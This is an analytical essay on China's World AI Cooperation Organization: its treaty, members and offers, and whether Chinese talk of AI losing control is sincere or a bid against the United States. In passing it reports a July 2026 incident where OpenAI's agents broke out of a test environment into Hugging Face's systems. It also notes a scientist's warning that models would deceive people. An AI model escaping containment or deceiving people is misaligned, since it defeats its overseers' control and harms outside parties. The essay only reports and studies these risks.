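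Chinese officials have presented their speed as proof of sincerity. In *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on the ratification, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that AI develops too fast for governance to wait. Scientists who fear catastrophe make the same argument, but the newspaper went on to complain that governance is fragmented and that few developing countries have a say in it.

WAICO was still taking shape in November, when Guo said that China would work to get it running but named no leader and gave no date for a first meeting. After the July signatures, WAICO's leadership and governance were still unsettled, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards-making.

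### What the members agreed to

The text of the agreement is public. SESEC cites a copy on the Digital Watch website, and Klerk reports that Russia's foreign ministry has also published it. Magliveras summarises Article 2 as giving WAICO four purposes. The first is to develop human-centred AI that is available to all. The second is to expand cooperation and create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, and the third is to give more countries access to the technology. The fourth is for members to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" collectively and to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

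Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- It will run a platform to match supply with demand among member states.
- It will strengthen cooperation on capacity building.
- It will align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, help their systems work together, and share good practice.
- It will encourage joint research and open-source development.
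- It will promote global AI governance and bring its work into line with the process at the UN.
- It will cooperate with other international organisations.

The first function is close to a marketplace, where a ministry that needs a model, a data centre or engineers can find a supplier. Since most members have little AI industry, China will presumably be the main supplier. Any rules on dangerous systems would have to come from the third function, which covers strategies and standards of every kind.

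WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session, with attention to geographical balance. It can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach one fails, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members. But the smallest quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 is just over 13, so it would take 14 votes if nobody abstained. With 38 members, the minimum would be 18. China has no veto under this procedure.

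The organisation can begin work with three members, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then be enough to pass a decision. By the same arithmetic it would take two, but his worry about an organisation in name only still applies, because China and Russia could decide everything between them until more countries ratify.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. Company money is unremarkable for an organisation that matches buyers with sellers, but it would be a more serious problem for one that judged whether the companies' products were safe.

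Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. A member may leave with at least a year's written notice, though it still owes any unpaid contributions.

WAICO follows the principles of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN system. SESEC lists support for the UN as the last of WAICO's three work priorities, after capacity building and matching supply with demand. The UN has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras thinks neither can produce binding law. He argues that if the organisation did produce binding rules, the UN would find it hard to leave WAICO out of UN discussions.

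Magliveras finds that the agreement does not detail the chair's powers or how the Council will turn the postal union's scale into actual contributions, and expects the rules of procedure and financial regulations to settle both. China's share of the budget will be a strong indication of how independent the Secretariat can be, but official accounts of the founding give no figure for it.

### Who joined and who stayed away

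SESEC lists 37 members and counts Russia under Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
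| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes no member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, and no country in the European Union. In October 2026 *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, noted the same absences among the original signatories and remarked that Westerners tend to dismiss the organisation as a show. Some of the absences closer to China are more telling. India is missing, although it belongs with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Singapore and Thailand are missing too, even though Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so a good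 many of those represented did not sign.

The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, which have all been under American sanctions at some point. They also include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, large democracies that belong to the G20, trade heavily with the West and have no obvious reason to join an alliance against it. Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the signatories as a group of Washington's opponents.

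The officials some countries sent to the signing suggest that their governments may want technology and investment. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and South Africa sent its minister of science, technology and innovation, according to BRICS Africa Channel. Kazakhstan sent its minister of artificial intelligence, who is also a deputy prime minister. This is only a hint, since other countries sent foreign ministers.

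China is the only member whose companies build frontier models on any scale, which is the most important fact about the membership of a body meant to prevent a catastrophe. The other large group of frontier developers is in the United States, so any agreement can restrain only Chinese developers and anyone else who wants to sell in the members' markets.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that neither a few states nor a few firms should govern AI on their own. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he added. His presence gave the organisation some of the UN's prestige, though WAICO is not a UN body.

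Guterres also asked for more than WAICO offers. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its report on the conference, he warned that AI could destabilise global security and called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. He also praised Chinese open-source models and said that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. Chinese state media had good reason to quote the praise, but the call for testing standards matters more to anyone who fears losing control of AI.

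### What China offered

Xi promised in his speech that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for people from developing countries. It would also set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of states: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. And it would install MAZU, an AI early-warning system for dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

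All of these are modest promises from the Chinese government, and in Caixin's summary none is conditional on joining WAICO. Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year, or about 27 a year for each of the other 37 founding members if nobody else received any. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a podcast from a Tsinghua University research centre, calls the places "specialized", which could mean degree courses or week-long seminars.

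MAZU is the offer most directly concerned with disasters, though it uses AI to protect people from dangerous weather and does not address dangers from AI itself. Better storm warnings could save many lives in a country with few weather stations and forecasters.

The National Development and Reform Commission's cooperation plan covers AI applications and the training of digital specialists, and it encourages countries to build international open-source communities together, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The commission published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation projects with the plan, its third such collection in three years. So this kind of work was under way before WAICO existed and would probably continue without it.

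Other leaders at the conference responded mainly to these practical offers. Caixin reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Thailand's prime minister wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking. One would expect these requests from governments that worry most about being left without AI and that gain more from a training course or a data centre than from a rule about frontier models.

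### What a body against a common catastrophe would need

WAICO's interest in development does not rule out a safety role. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear power and nuclear medicine, and it also sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. But a body meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would at least have to be able to test dangerous models by common methods, collect reports of serious incidents, inspect developers, and set limits that its members obey.

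Shared testing is the function WAICO could most easily acquire. The agreement already allows it to align technical standards, and the Council could set up a working group on evaluations without an amendment. The 2025 Action Plan had suggested that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight (their developers publish the trained parameters), so WAICO's testers could examine them without the companies' permission. Testing would do the most good before release, but that would require the companies' cooperation. The Secretariat would also need specialists, who are scarce everywhere and especially in most member states.

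Incident reporting is not one of the six functions. The Council could probably start a voluntary scheme under the organization's purpose of addressing risks collectively, and it would be cheap to run, but it would be hard to get governments to use it. The agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not oblige any member to tell the others when a model has escaped a test environment or attacked an outside system. China would have to volunteer embarrassing news about its own companies, and American companies would have no reason to report to Shanghai. The registry of serious incidents that scientists asked for in October 2026 would have limited use if it covered only one of the two countries where most such incidents are likely to happen.

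WAICO has no provision for inspection, and adding it would be much harder. Inspectors need a right to enter laboratories and data centres, or at least to demand records. A working group can't create that right, so members would probably have to negotiate a new agreement. SESEC describes WAICO as committed to respect for national sovereignty, which Chinese diplomats usually take to exclude outside supervision. The restriction to civilian AI would also keep inspectors away from military systems, where a catastrophe could start as easily as in civilian ones. The European Union's AI Act exempts military uses too.

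The agreement sets no limits on AI development, such as a capability that developers must not build or a level of risk at which they must stop. The Council could in theory adopt limits while aligning governance rules, and because no member has a veto, it could do so over China's objection. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might issue legally binding principles without a further treaty, but none of the functions he lists includes a power to enforce them. Standards could still spread if member states buy Chinese systems and adopt the technical rules that come with them, though SESEC leaves open whether that will happen. Those rules would make systems compatible, but would prevent someone from building a dangerous system only by accident.

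These gaps are not a uniquely Chinese failing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, concluded a binding convention on AI in 2024, but according to Magliveras, no state had ratified it by August 2026. No international body inspects frontier AI developers. WAICO's founders, however, were free to write its mandate as they chose, since Western governments were not there to object. They included work on risk and listed a platform for supply and demand first among its functions.

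## The view that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI

Some people who work on AI risk believe that Chinese leaders mean what they say about AI escaping human control. If these people are right, China and the United States share a fear that could be the basis for an agreement, regardless of what Chinese officials say about American hegemony.

MIRI makes the most compact case for this view in a three-page memo of quotations from Chinese officials and scientists, published in July 2026. MIRI says the quotations demonstrate "their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". MIRI has a stake in the question because the international limits it campaigns for would achieve little without China.

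Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion from technical research. He put "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in the title of an issue of his newsletter, Import AI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gave an American interviewer much the same impression. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes the two countries' AI communities as "similarly structured" and both societies as worried about rapid, disruptive change in *Chinese AI*.

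At its strongest, the case has three premises:

1. Senior Chinese officials have voiced the fear for years, to foreign audiences and to each other.
2. Scientists who hold the shared-threat view advise the Chinese state and have set up an institution with its support.
3. A ruling party that prizes control has its own reasons to fear machines that escape it.

MIRI's memo has material for the first two claims but does not argue for the third. The case depends on the third to explain why leaders with such different politics would share a fear with researchers in California.

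### Officials' warnings since 2023

Britain chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Clark and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi were among the invited speakers. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked both by name, then spoke about AI in some of the most direct language any Chinese official has used on the subject.

According to the UN Security Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Zhang wanted rules to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He asked countries to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could press "the pause button at critical moments". He also told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That is close to a limit on what companies may build, and the 2023 Initiative, which Xi announced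 three months later, contains nothing as blunt.

MIRI quotes Zhang as saying "stop button" because it used the Chinese mission's English version. Zhang spoke in Chinese, so "stop button" and "pause button" are both translations. The difference is small, although "pause" suggests that development will start again.

More seriously, MIRI's memo leaves out other parts of the same speech. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony" and of maliciously obstructing other countries' progress. He also said that whether AI turns out good or evil depends on how people use and regulate it, and towards the end he called for a community with a shared future. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* focused on the accusation, and its account of the speech bears little resemblance to the memo's.

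Mozambique's representative sounded more alarmed than Zhang at the same meeting, warning of "catastrophic outcomes" from models that surpass their creators' control. The representative also proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Many governments talked this way in the months after ChatGPT's release, so such remarks are weak evidence that fear of AI drives a country's foreign policy.

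Chinese diplomats at the UN have also emphasized issues other than losing control of AI. On another occasion, Zhang urged China to do more "forward-looking" AI research because the technology had become a focus of competition between great powers, Zhao Ziwen reported in the South China Morning Post. His successor, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI is not a cake for a small group of people and that China opposes discriminatory barriers, according to Minlu Zhang's China Daily article *China's envoy* (2024).

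People who believe the warnings can reasonably answer that a government can fear a technology and also resent a rival for withholding it. Zhang's complaint about hegemony shows that he had a second purpose, but not that he was insincere in warning about AI.

The next warning came from a much more senior official, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, answering questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, after giving a speech. In the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compares AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe pressing the accelerator without a working brake. He warns that "disorderly competition"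 between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large danger that people can see coming and ignore. He wants the UN to play a central role, as it has in nuclear safety and biosecurity, so that AI does not become a "Pandora's box".

MIRI again gives a stronger version than the Chinese government's official summary. Citing a video of the event, it quotes Ding as warning against allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", which implies that the dangerous race has already begun. In the official summary, countries might "descend into" such a race. China Daily (2025) also describes competition that "continues without order or regulation", so MIRI's wording seems defensible.

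In every version, though, Ding's rhino is competition between states. He did not say that AI systems might act on their own, and he added that China had robust regulations and was confident of managing the technology well. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), an analysis by a Chinese policy consultancy, interprets his unspoken message as being that China is not the United States. The part of his answer that most resembles the scientists' warnings is the comparison with nuclear and biological dangers, nearly the same pair they chose in the *Statement on AI Risk*.

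Both of these speeches were for foreigners. The Politburo's study sessions are better evidence because leaders there mainly address the Party, though they know the state will publish a summary. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second session on AI. The published summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. At another session in January 2026, Xi raised the danger of losing control while discussing future technologies in general.

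Zhang asked for "risk warning and response mechanisms" in 2023, and Xi used almost the same list as the Politburo in his speech of July 2026. Chinese officials have therefore asked for the same mechanisms for three years, in front of different audiences, so they probably didn't invent the concern for one conference, though none of them has said which emergency they have in mind.

### How far the memo can be trusted

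MIRI's memo has twelve entries. Seven quote or describe statements by Chinese officials or declarations that China joined, and the rest concern scientists and scholars. Of the official entries, only the quotations from Zhang in 2023 and Xi in 2026 mention AI getting beyond human control. Another reports Xi's agreement with President Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The others are about coordination, rules and competition. All the quotations that mention extinction or "existential risks" come from the scholars. A quick reader could easily mistake these for official statements and conclude that the Chinese government had warned of human extinction.

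The selection is not simply biased towards alarm, however, because MIRI also missed evidence that would have helped it. It does not mention the Politburo sessions. It quotes the 2023 Initiative without the clause on keeping AI under human control. From the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at a British summit in November 2023, it takes a mild passage about human-centric AI and leaves out the one on "serious, even catastrophic, harm". (MIRI also counts thirty signatory countries, where Singer and colleagues' list comes to twenty-eight and the European Union.)

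An earlier version of the memo, from April 2026, relied on thin evidence about Xi himself. In it, MIRI quoted an August 2024 Economist article that said Xi had signalled that he took the "doomers" seriously. The article's evidence was a July 2024 decision by the Party's Central Committee to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The decision placed AI near pandemics and cybersecurity, but Singer and colleagues point out that the Party's official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The July version of the memo replaces the Economist article with Xi's own words on loss of control, which are much better evidence.

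### Three scientists and what they have said

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who helps convene the meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, may be the most respected computer scientist in China. He runs an institute and a college of AI at Tsinghua University, and the undergraduate programme named after him has produced many founders of Chinese AI companies. Xi has written him a public letter of praise. In July 2024, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in Singer and colleagues' translation. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

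Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies brain-inspired AI and ethics. He signed the *Statement on AI Risk* and a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. At the Security Council meeting where Zhang spoke, Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he told an American audience that nobody has a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough.

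Zeng also has official standing. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and he directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks and lists Zeng as its last author. Its listed affiliations include the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is researchers' term for keeping AI systems that are smarter than people in line with human intentions, and its use in the laboratory's name suggests that the Chinese authorities don't dismiss the problem as a foreign fantasy.

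Xue Lan, a policy scholar, has the most direct route into government of the three men. He heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua and advises the State Council from outside. MIRI says that all three have expressed concern about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but it quotes Xue only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented. Singer and colleagues cite better evidence, a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that Xue and Yao co-wrote with others, which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

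Clark also bases his claim about shared risks on scientists' work. His newsletter item discusses the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of some twenty Chinese and Western models, and he was struck that its findings "rhyme" with those of Western companies. The assessment is most likely *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory's researchers evaluated models in seven areas of critical risk. They follow what they call the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance in step with capability.

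This shows that researchers at a leading Chinese laboratory measure the same dangers as their Western colleagues, by similar methods. Clark's title calls them "China", which is too broad a label. Concordia AI also publishes safety scores for 47 frontier models in Chinese and English, covering loss of control among other risks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* notes that it does so "without apparent difficulty". The government evidently tolerates public discussion of the problem, though it may do so without acting on the research.

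### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The strongest sign of official interest in these scientists' concerns is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models. Several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent, and Chinese panellists said so publicly at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward for the role. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN with a name close to CnAISDA's.

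CnAISDA's backers launched it in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIRI wrongly dates the launch to June 2025, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had already reported it on 2 April. MIRI cites a study that Singer and colleagues published that June, and probably mistook the study's date for the founding date. Because of this error, Yao's warning about deceptive models, which MIRI places "not long after" the founding, seems to have come days after it rather than four months. MIRI also puts Yao, Zeng and Xue in the association's "leadership", while Singer and colleagues more cautiously describe them as people involved in building it.

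CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes, and it also advises the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its public champion, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department backed it.

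What it lacks is easier to list. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025:

- it did not test models itself, though some of its members did;
- it had no power to impose safety requirements on Chinese developers;
- it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff;
- its website was only in English.

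Even the name changes with the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, and after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA seems to exist largely for a foreign audience. It has an English website and no budget, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. But its founding text expresses alarm about AI in Chinese as well as in English. The English version calls for thresholds that would give early warning of AI systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version asks only for early warning, without thresholds, but it does include the words for "catastrophic" and "existential". None of China's four main official texts on AI goes that far in either language. The drafters could have softened the Chinese version if the alarm had been meant only for foreign readers.

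The same founding text says that the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. If applied, this would most obviously limit the release of open-weight models, which nobody can recall afterwards, and would restrict Chinese companies in particular because they publish so many. Fu, the association's best-known advocate, favoured cooperation against catastrophic risk but defended open models in an article about the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but said that their openness makes problems easier to find, and she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful ones could lead to catastrophe.

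### Access and influence

These scientists clearly have access to the state. Whether they influence it is less clear, and outsiders can only look for traces.

In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The clause appeared almost word for word in the 2023 Initiative, and Xi used it in 2026. This is the best evidence that experts' language can pass from an advisory committee to the top leader within five years. The clause may have spread so easily because it commits nobody to anything specific. Singer and colleagues think that in 2021 officials were more immediately concerned with controlling the content AI systems produce.

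Zheng Nanning's briefing of the Politburo in April 2025 is another possible sign. It is not publicly known whether he gave the leaders the warning about self-improving AI that he later gave in public. But the summary of that session is more concrete about warning systems than earlier Party statements on AI, and Singer and colleagues take this as a hint that the leaders were listening to the scientists behind CnAISDA.

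In other cases, they clearly failed to influence official documents. On the day Shanghai released its declaration on AI governance, Yao said that humanity might be "eliminated", but the declaration deals mostly with hackers, disinformation and data theft. Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, which the association would pass if top leaders engaged seriously with frontier risks there and made concrete commitments. The result was the 2025 Action Plan, which does not mention loss of control and leaves out even the clause that Xue's committee had helped to establish. Xi's speech a year later would have done better on serious engagement, but not much better on concrete commitments.

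The scientists who warn about AI are not always the ones who represent China. The UN appointed two Chinese experts to its new scientific panel on AI, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes their profiles as oriented towards industrialisation and capacity building. The UN formally made the choice, so the appointments are only weak evidence of Beijing's preferences.

Scientists' influence on government is slow and partial in most countries. The American government has not adopted the views of Hinton and Bengio, who are at least as eminent as Yao. By that standard, the Chinese scientists have done rather well in getting their government to use their language. Judging whether they have also changed its decisions would require looking at regulations and budgets rather than speeches.

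### A party that prizes control

The third premise is that Chinese leaders have their own reason to want AI under firm control, whether or not they read Western researchers or care about humanity in the abstract. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China can act beyond its reach. On this argument, an AI system that copied itself across networks and ignored instructions would pose the same kind of threat as an independent organisation, or perhaps a worse one, because the Party could not arrest it.

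Singer and colleagues add that China's internet controls keep many foreign AI products away from ordinary citizens, so a model that went wrong inside the country would probably cause its leaders more trouble than one that went wrong abroad. As Chinese models improve, a dangerous model becomes more likely to come from a Chinese company.

Kyle Chan makes the main objection in *China is scared of AI* (2026), an essay for The New York Times. He argues that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. In his account, Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence, and unrest that could threaten the Party. These are also fears of losing control, but of society rather than of AI. If he is right, a party that prizes control has many reasons to fear AI even if no machine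 escapes, and the premise supports a different explanation of the language equally well.

Chan also explains why the fear of runaway AI might be sincere and still have little effect. Many American researchers worry that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but with less computing power, and according to Chan, they think the critical moment is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. A government that thinks the danger is far off can warn about it sincerely and still encourage its companies to catch up with American ones, as Chan believes they are trying to do.

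But he does find "limited signs" that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously, and says that higher levels of government now discuss runaway AI. Chinese state media widely covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American breakouts. Chinese officials can talk about loss of control more easily when the AI is American, so the warning does not show how openly they would discuss a Chinese model that did the same. Still, agents that break into other people's computers are a present danger, and officials can fear them whatever they think about superintelligence.

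Clark does not conclude from this shared fear that the United States should trust China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), his statement to a congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he called winning the race to build powerful AI "necessary but not sufficient", because the United States also has to get safety right. In September 2026 he still wanted to keep the American lead and the restrictions on chip exports, according to WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He compared the situation to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. This version of the view is more modest than MIRI's and easier to defend. It requires Chinese leaders to fear an AI disaster enough to bargain over it, but they can still want an advantage over the United States.

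## The view that the language is a bid for position against the United States

Many analysts of Chinese policy can explain the appeals to humanity by China's rivalry with the United States, without mentioning the risk of AI escaping human control. They see the two countries competing to supply the rest of the world with AI and to write the rules for it. In that competition, talk of fairness and common benefit helps win over governments that have yet to choose a supplier.

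Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, calls WAICO "China's bid to compete with the US on global AI governance" in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech. She also describes it as a way to get developing countries to use China's AI "stack", its chips, models and software together. She writes that Xi is betting the Shanghai organisation will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following other people's rules. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, expects Washington to dismiss Xi's lines about respecting other civilizations. But she writes that American policymakers "are not the target audience" and that Xi was speaking to countries without frontier AI companies, which is most of the world.

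### How the appeal would work

Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* summarises the views of the analysts Reuters interviewed, who divide power over AI into four layers: access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. The United States leads in most of these. China is behind in chips and has few allies among rich countries, so its best prospects are in finished models and standards, where success depends on what other governments choose.

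Chinese officials describe AI as a good that should benefit everyone. By that reasoning, a country that withholds chips or models harms humanity as well as its competitor. This lets China present its own grievance as one that other countries share. Kenya, for example, has much more reason to care whether poor countries get AI than whether Huawei can buy American processors. China then offers these countries cheap models, training and help with infrastructure. Governments that accept may vote with China at the UN and adopt technical standards that suit Chinese products. They may also build public services on Chinese models, which would be expensive to replace later.

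Chinese officials seek what they call *huayuquan*, or "discourse power", which is the ability to set the words and rules in which states settle international questions. Western scholars connected the "shared future" formula with this kind of ambition before China applied it to AI. Liza Tobin, in a 2018 article for the Texas National Security Review, interpreted the formula as a plan to make the international environment fit China's system of government and its rise to global leadership. Nadège Rolland, in a 2020 report for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, thought that China's leaders wanted a partial and loose hegemony that included much of the developing world, rather than rule over the whole world.

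*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, contains a good example of discourse power. Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO frames AI safety and governance as distributing capabilities to states that lack them. If other governments accept that definition, giving away training courses counts as governing AI, while restricting exports counts as obstructing it.

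### Li Qiang's speech and the American plan

Premier Li Qiang made the argument about exclusion on 26 July 2025, in the speech where he proposed the organisation that became WAICO. He said that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI an "exclusive game" for them. The fullest English quotation is in *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*, a Bloomberg story reposted by Parwaz Radio. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that Li also complained about chip supply and limits on talent exchanges.

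China's premier did not name the United States in his speech, and he did talk about risk. But the risks that Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) reports from the speech are job losses and economic upheaval, which a government could worry about without fearing that people will lose control of AI.

China released its 2025 Action Plan on the day Li spoke, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and several news reports note the short interval. The timing makes it look as though China was replying to Washington.

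The dates are weak evidence for this view. Shanghai has held the conference since 2018, and *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) shows that Chinese officials regularly use it to publish policy documents. They had released the Shanghai Declaration there the year before the plan. Several ministries are also unlikely to have agreed on the plan's thirteen points and translated them in three days. Li could more easily have changed his speech in that time, so the timing is stronger evidence for his remarks about monopoly than for the plan. Xi announced the 2023 Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, but that timing is also weak evidence because he spoke at a large international forum that China had to arrange long in advance.

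Thome's history of the conference presents a more serious problem for the view that American restrictions produced the language. In September 2018, four years before the first broad controls on AI chips, Xi sent the first conference a letter that called AI a development opportunity and said it would raise new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. He asked all countries to deepen cooperation. The controls cannot explain the letter, but they may explain what Chinese officials added later, since the passages Thome quotes from it contain no complaint about monopolies or barriers.

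### The American moves that gave China an audience

Li's argument depended on foreign governments feeling excluded themselves, and American policy has made some feel that way. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that extended export controls to certain model weights and to access to large-scale computing. The framework sorted countries into tiers and would have limited chip sales to most of them. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but by then many governments had learned that Washington might restrict access to AI for countries other than China.

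On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. The company said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because it could not immediately check its users' nationality, it suspended access more broadly. Financial Express reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but continued to offer Mythos 5, which is designed for defensive cybersecurity work, only to approved organisations.

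Xi spoke in Shanghai 17 days later. By then, a foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 already knew the danger of depending on one country. Blablová thinks episodes like this may make China look more stable and predictable than the United States.

The third American move was Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for critical minerals, chips and AI that the United States launched late in 2025. It had 24 members by June 2026, and 35 countries had endorsed its joint statement on AI, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). Reuters made the same comparison in its report on Xi's speech, which ran in The Straits Times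 as *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine other Pax Silica participants: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They affirmed that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and agreed to protect sensitive technologies from undue foreign influence, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). This is close to what Xi means when he accuses others of overstretching national security. Pax Silica is no longer limited to rich Western allies, but so far none of the nine is among WAICO's 37 named members.

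Pax Silica also has critics in the developing world. The Philippines has offered a 4,000-acre site for electronics manufacturing and expects to sign the framework agreement by the end of 2026. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that campaigners there object to possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities. China's language about fairness could appeal to people like them, though a Chinese industrial park might well meet the same objections.

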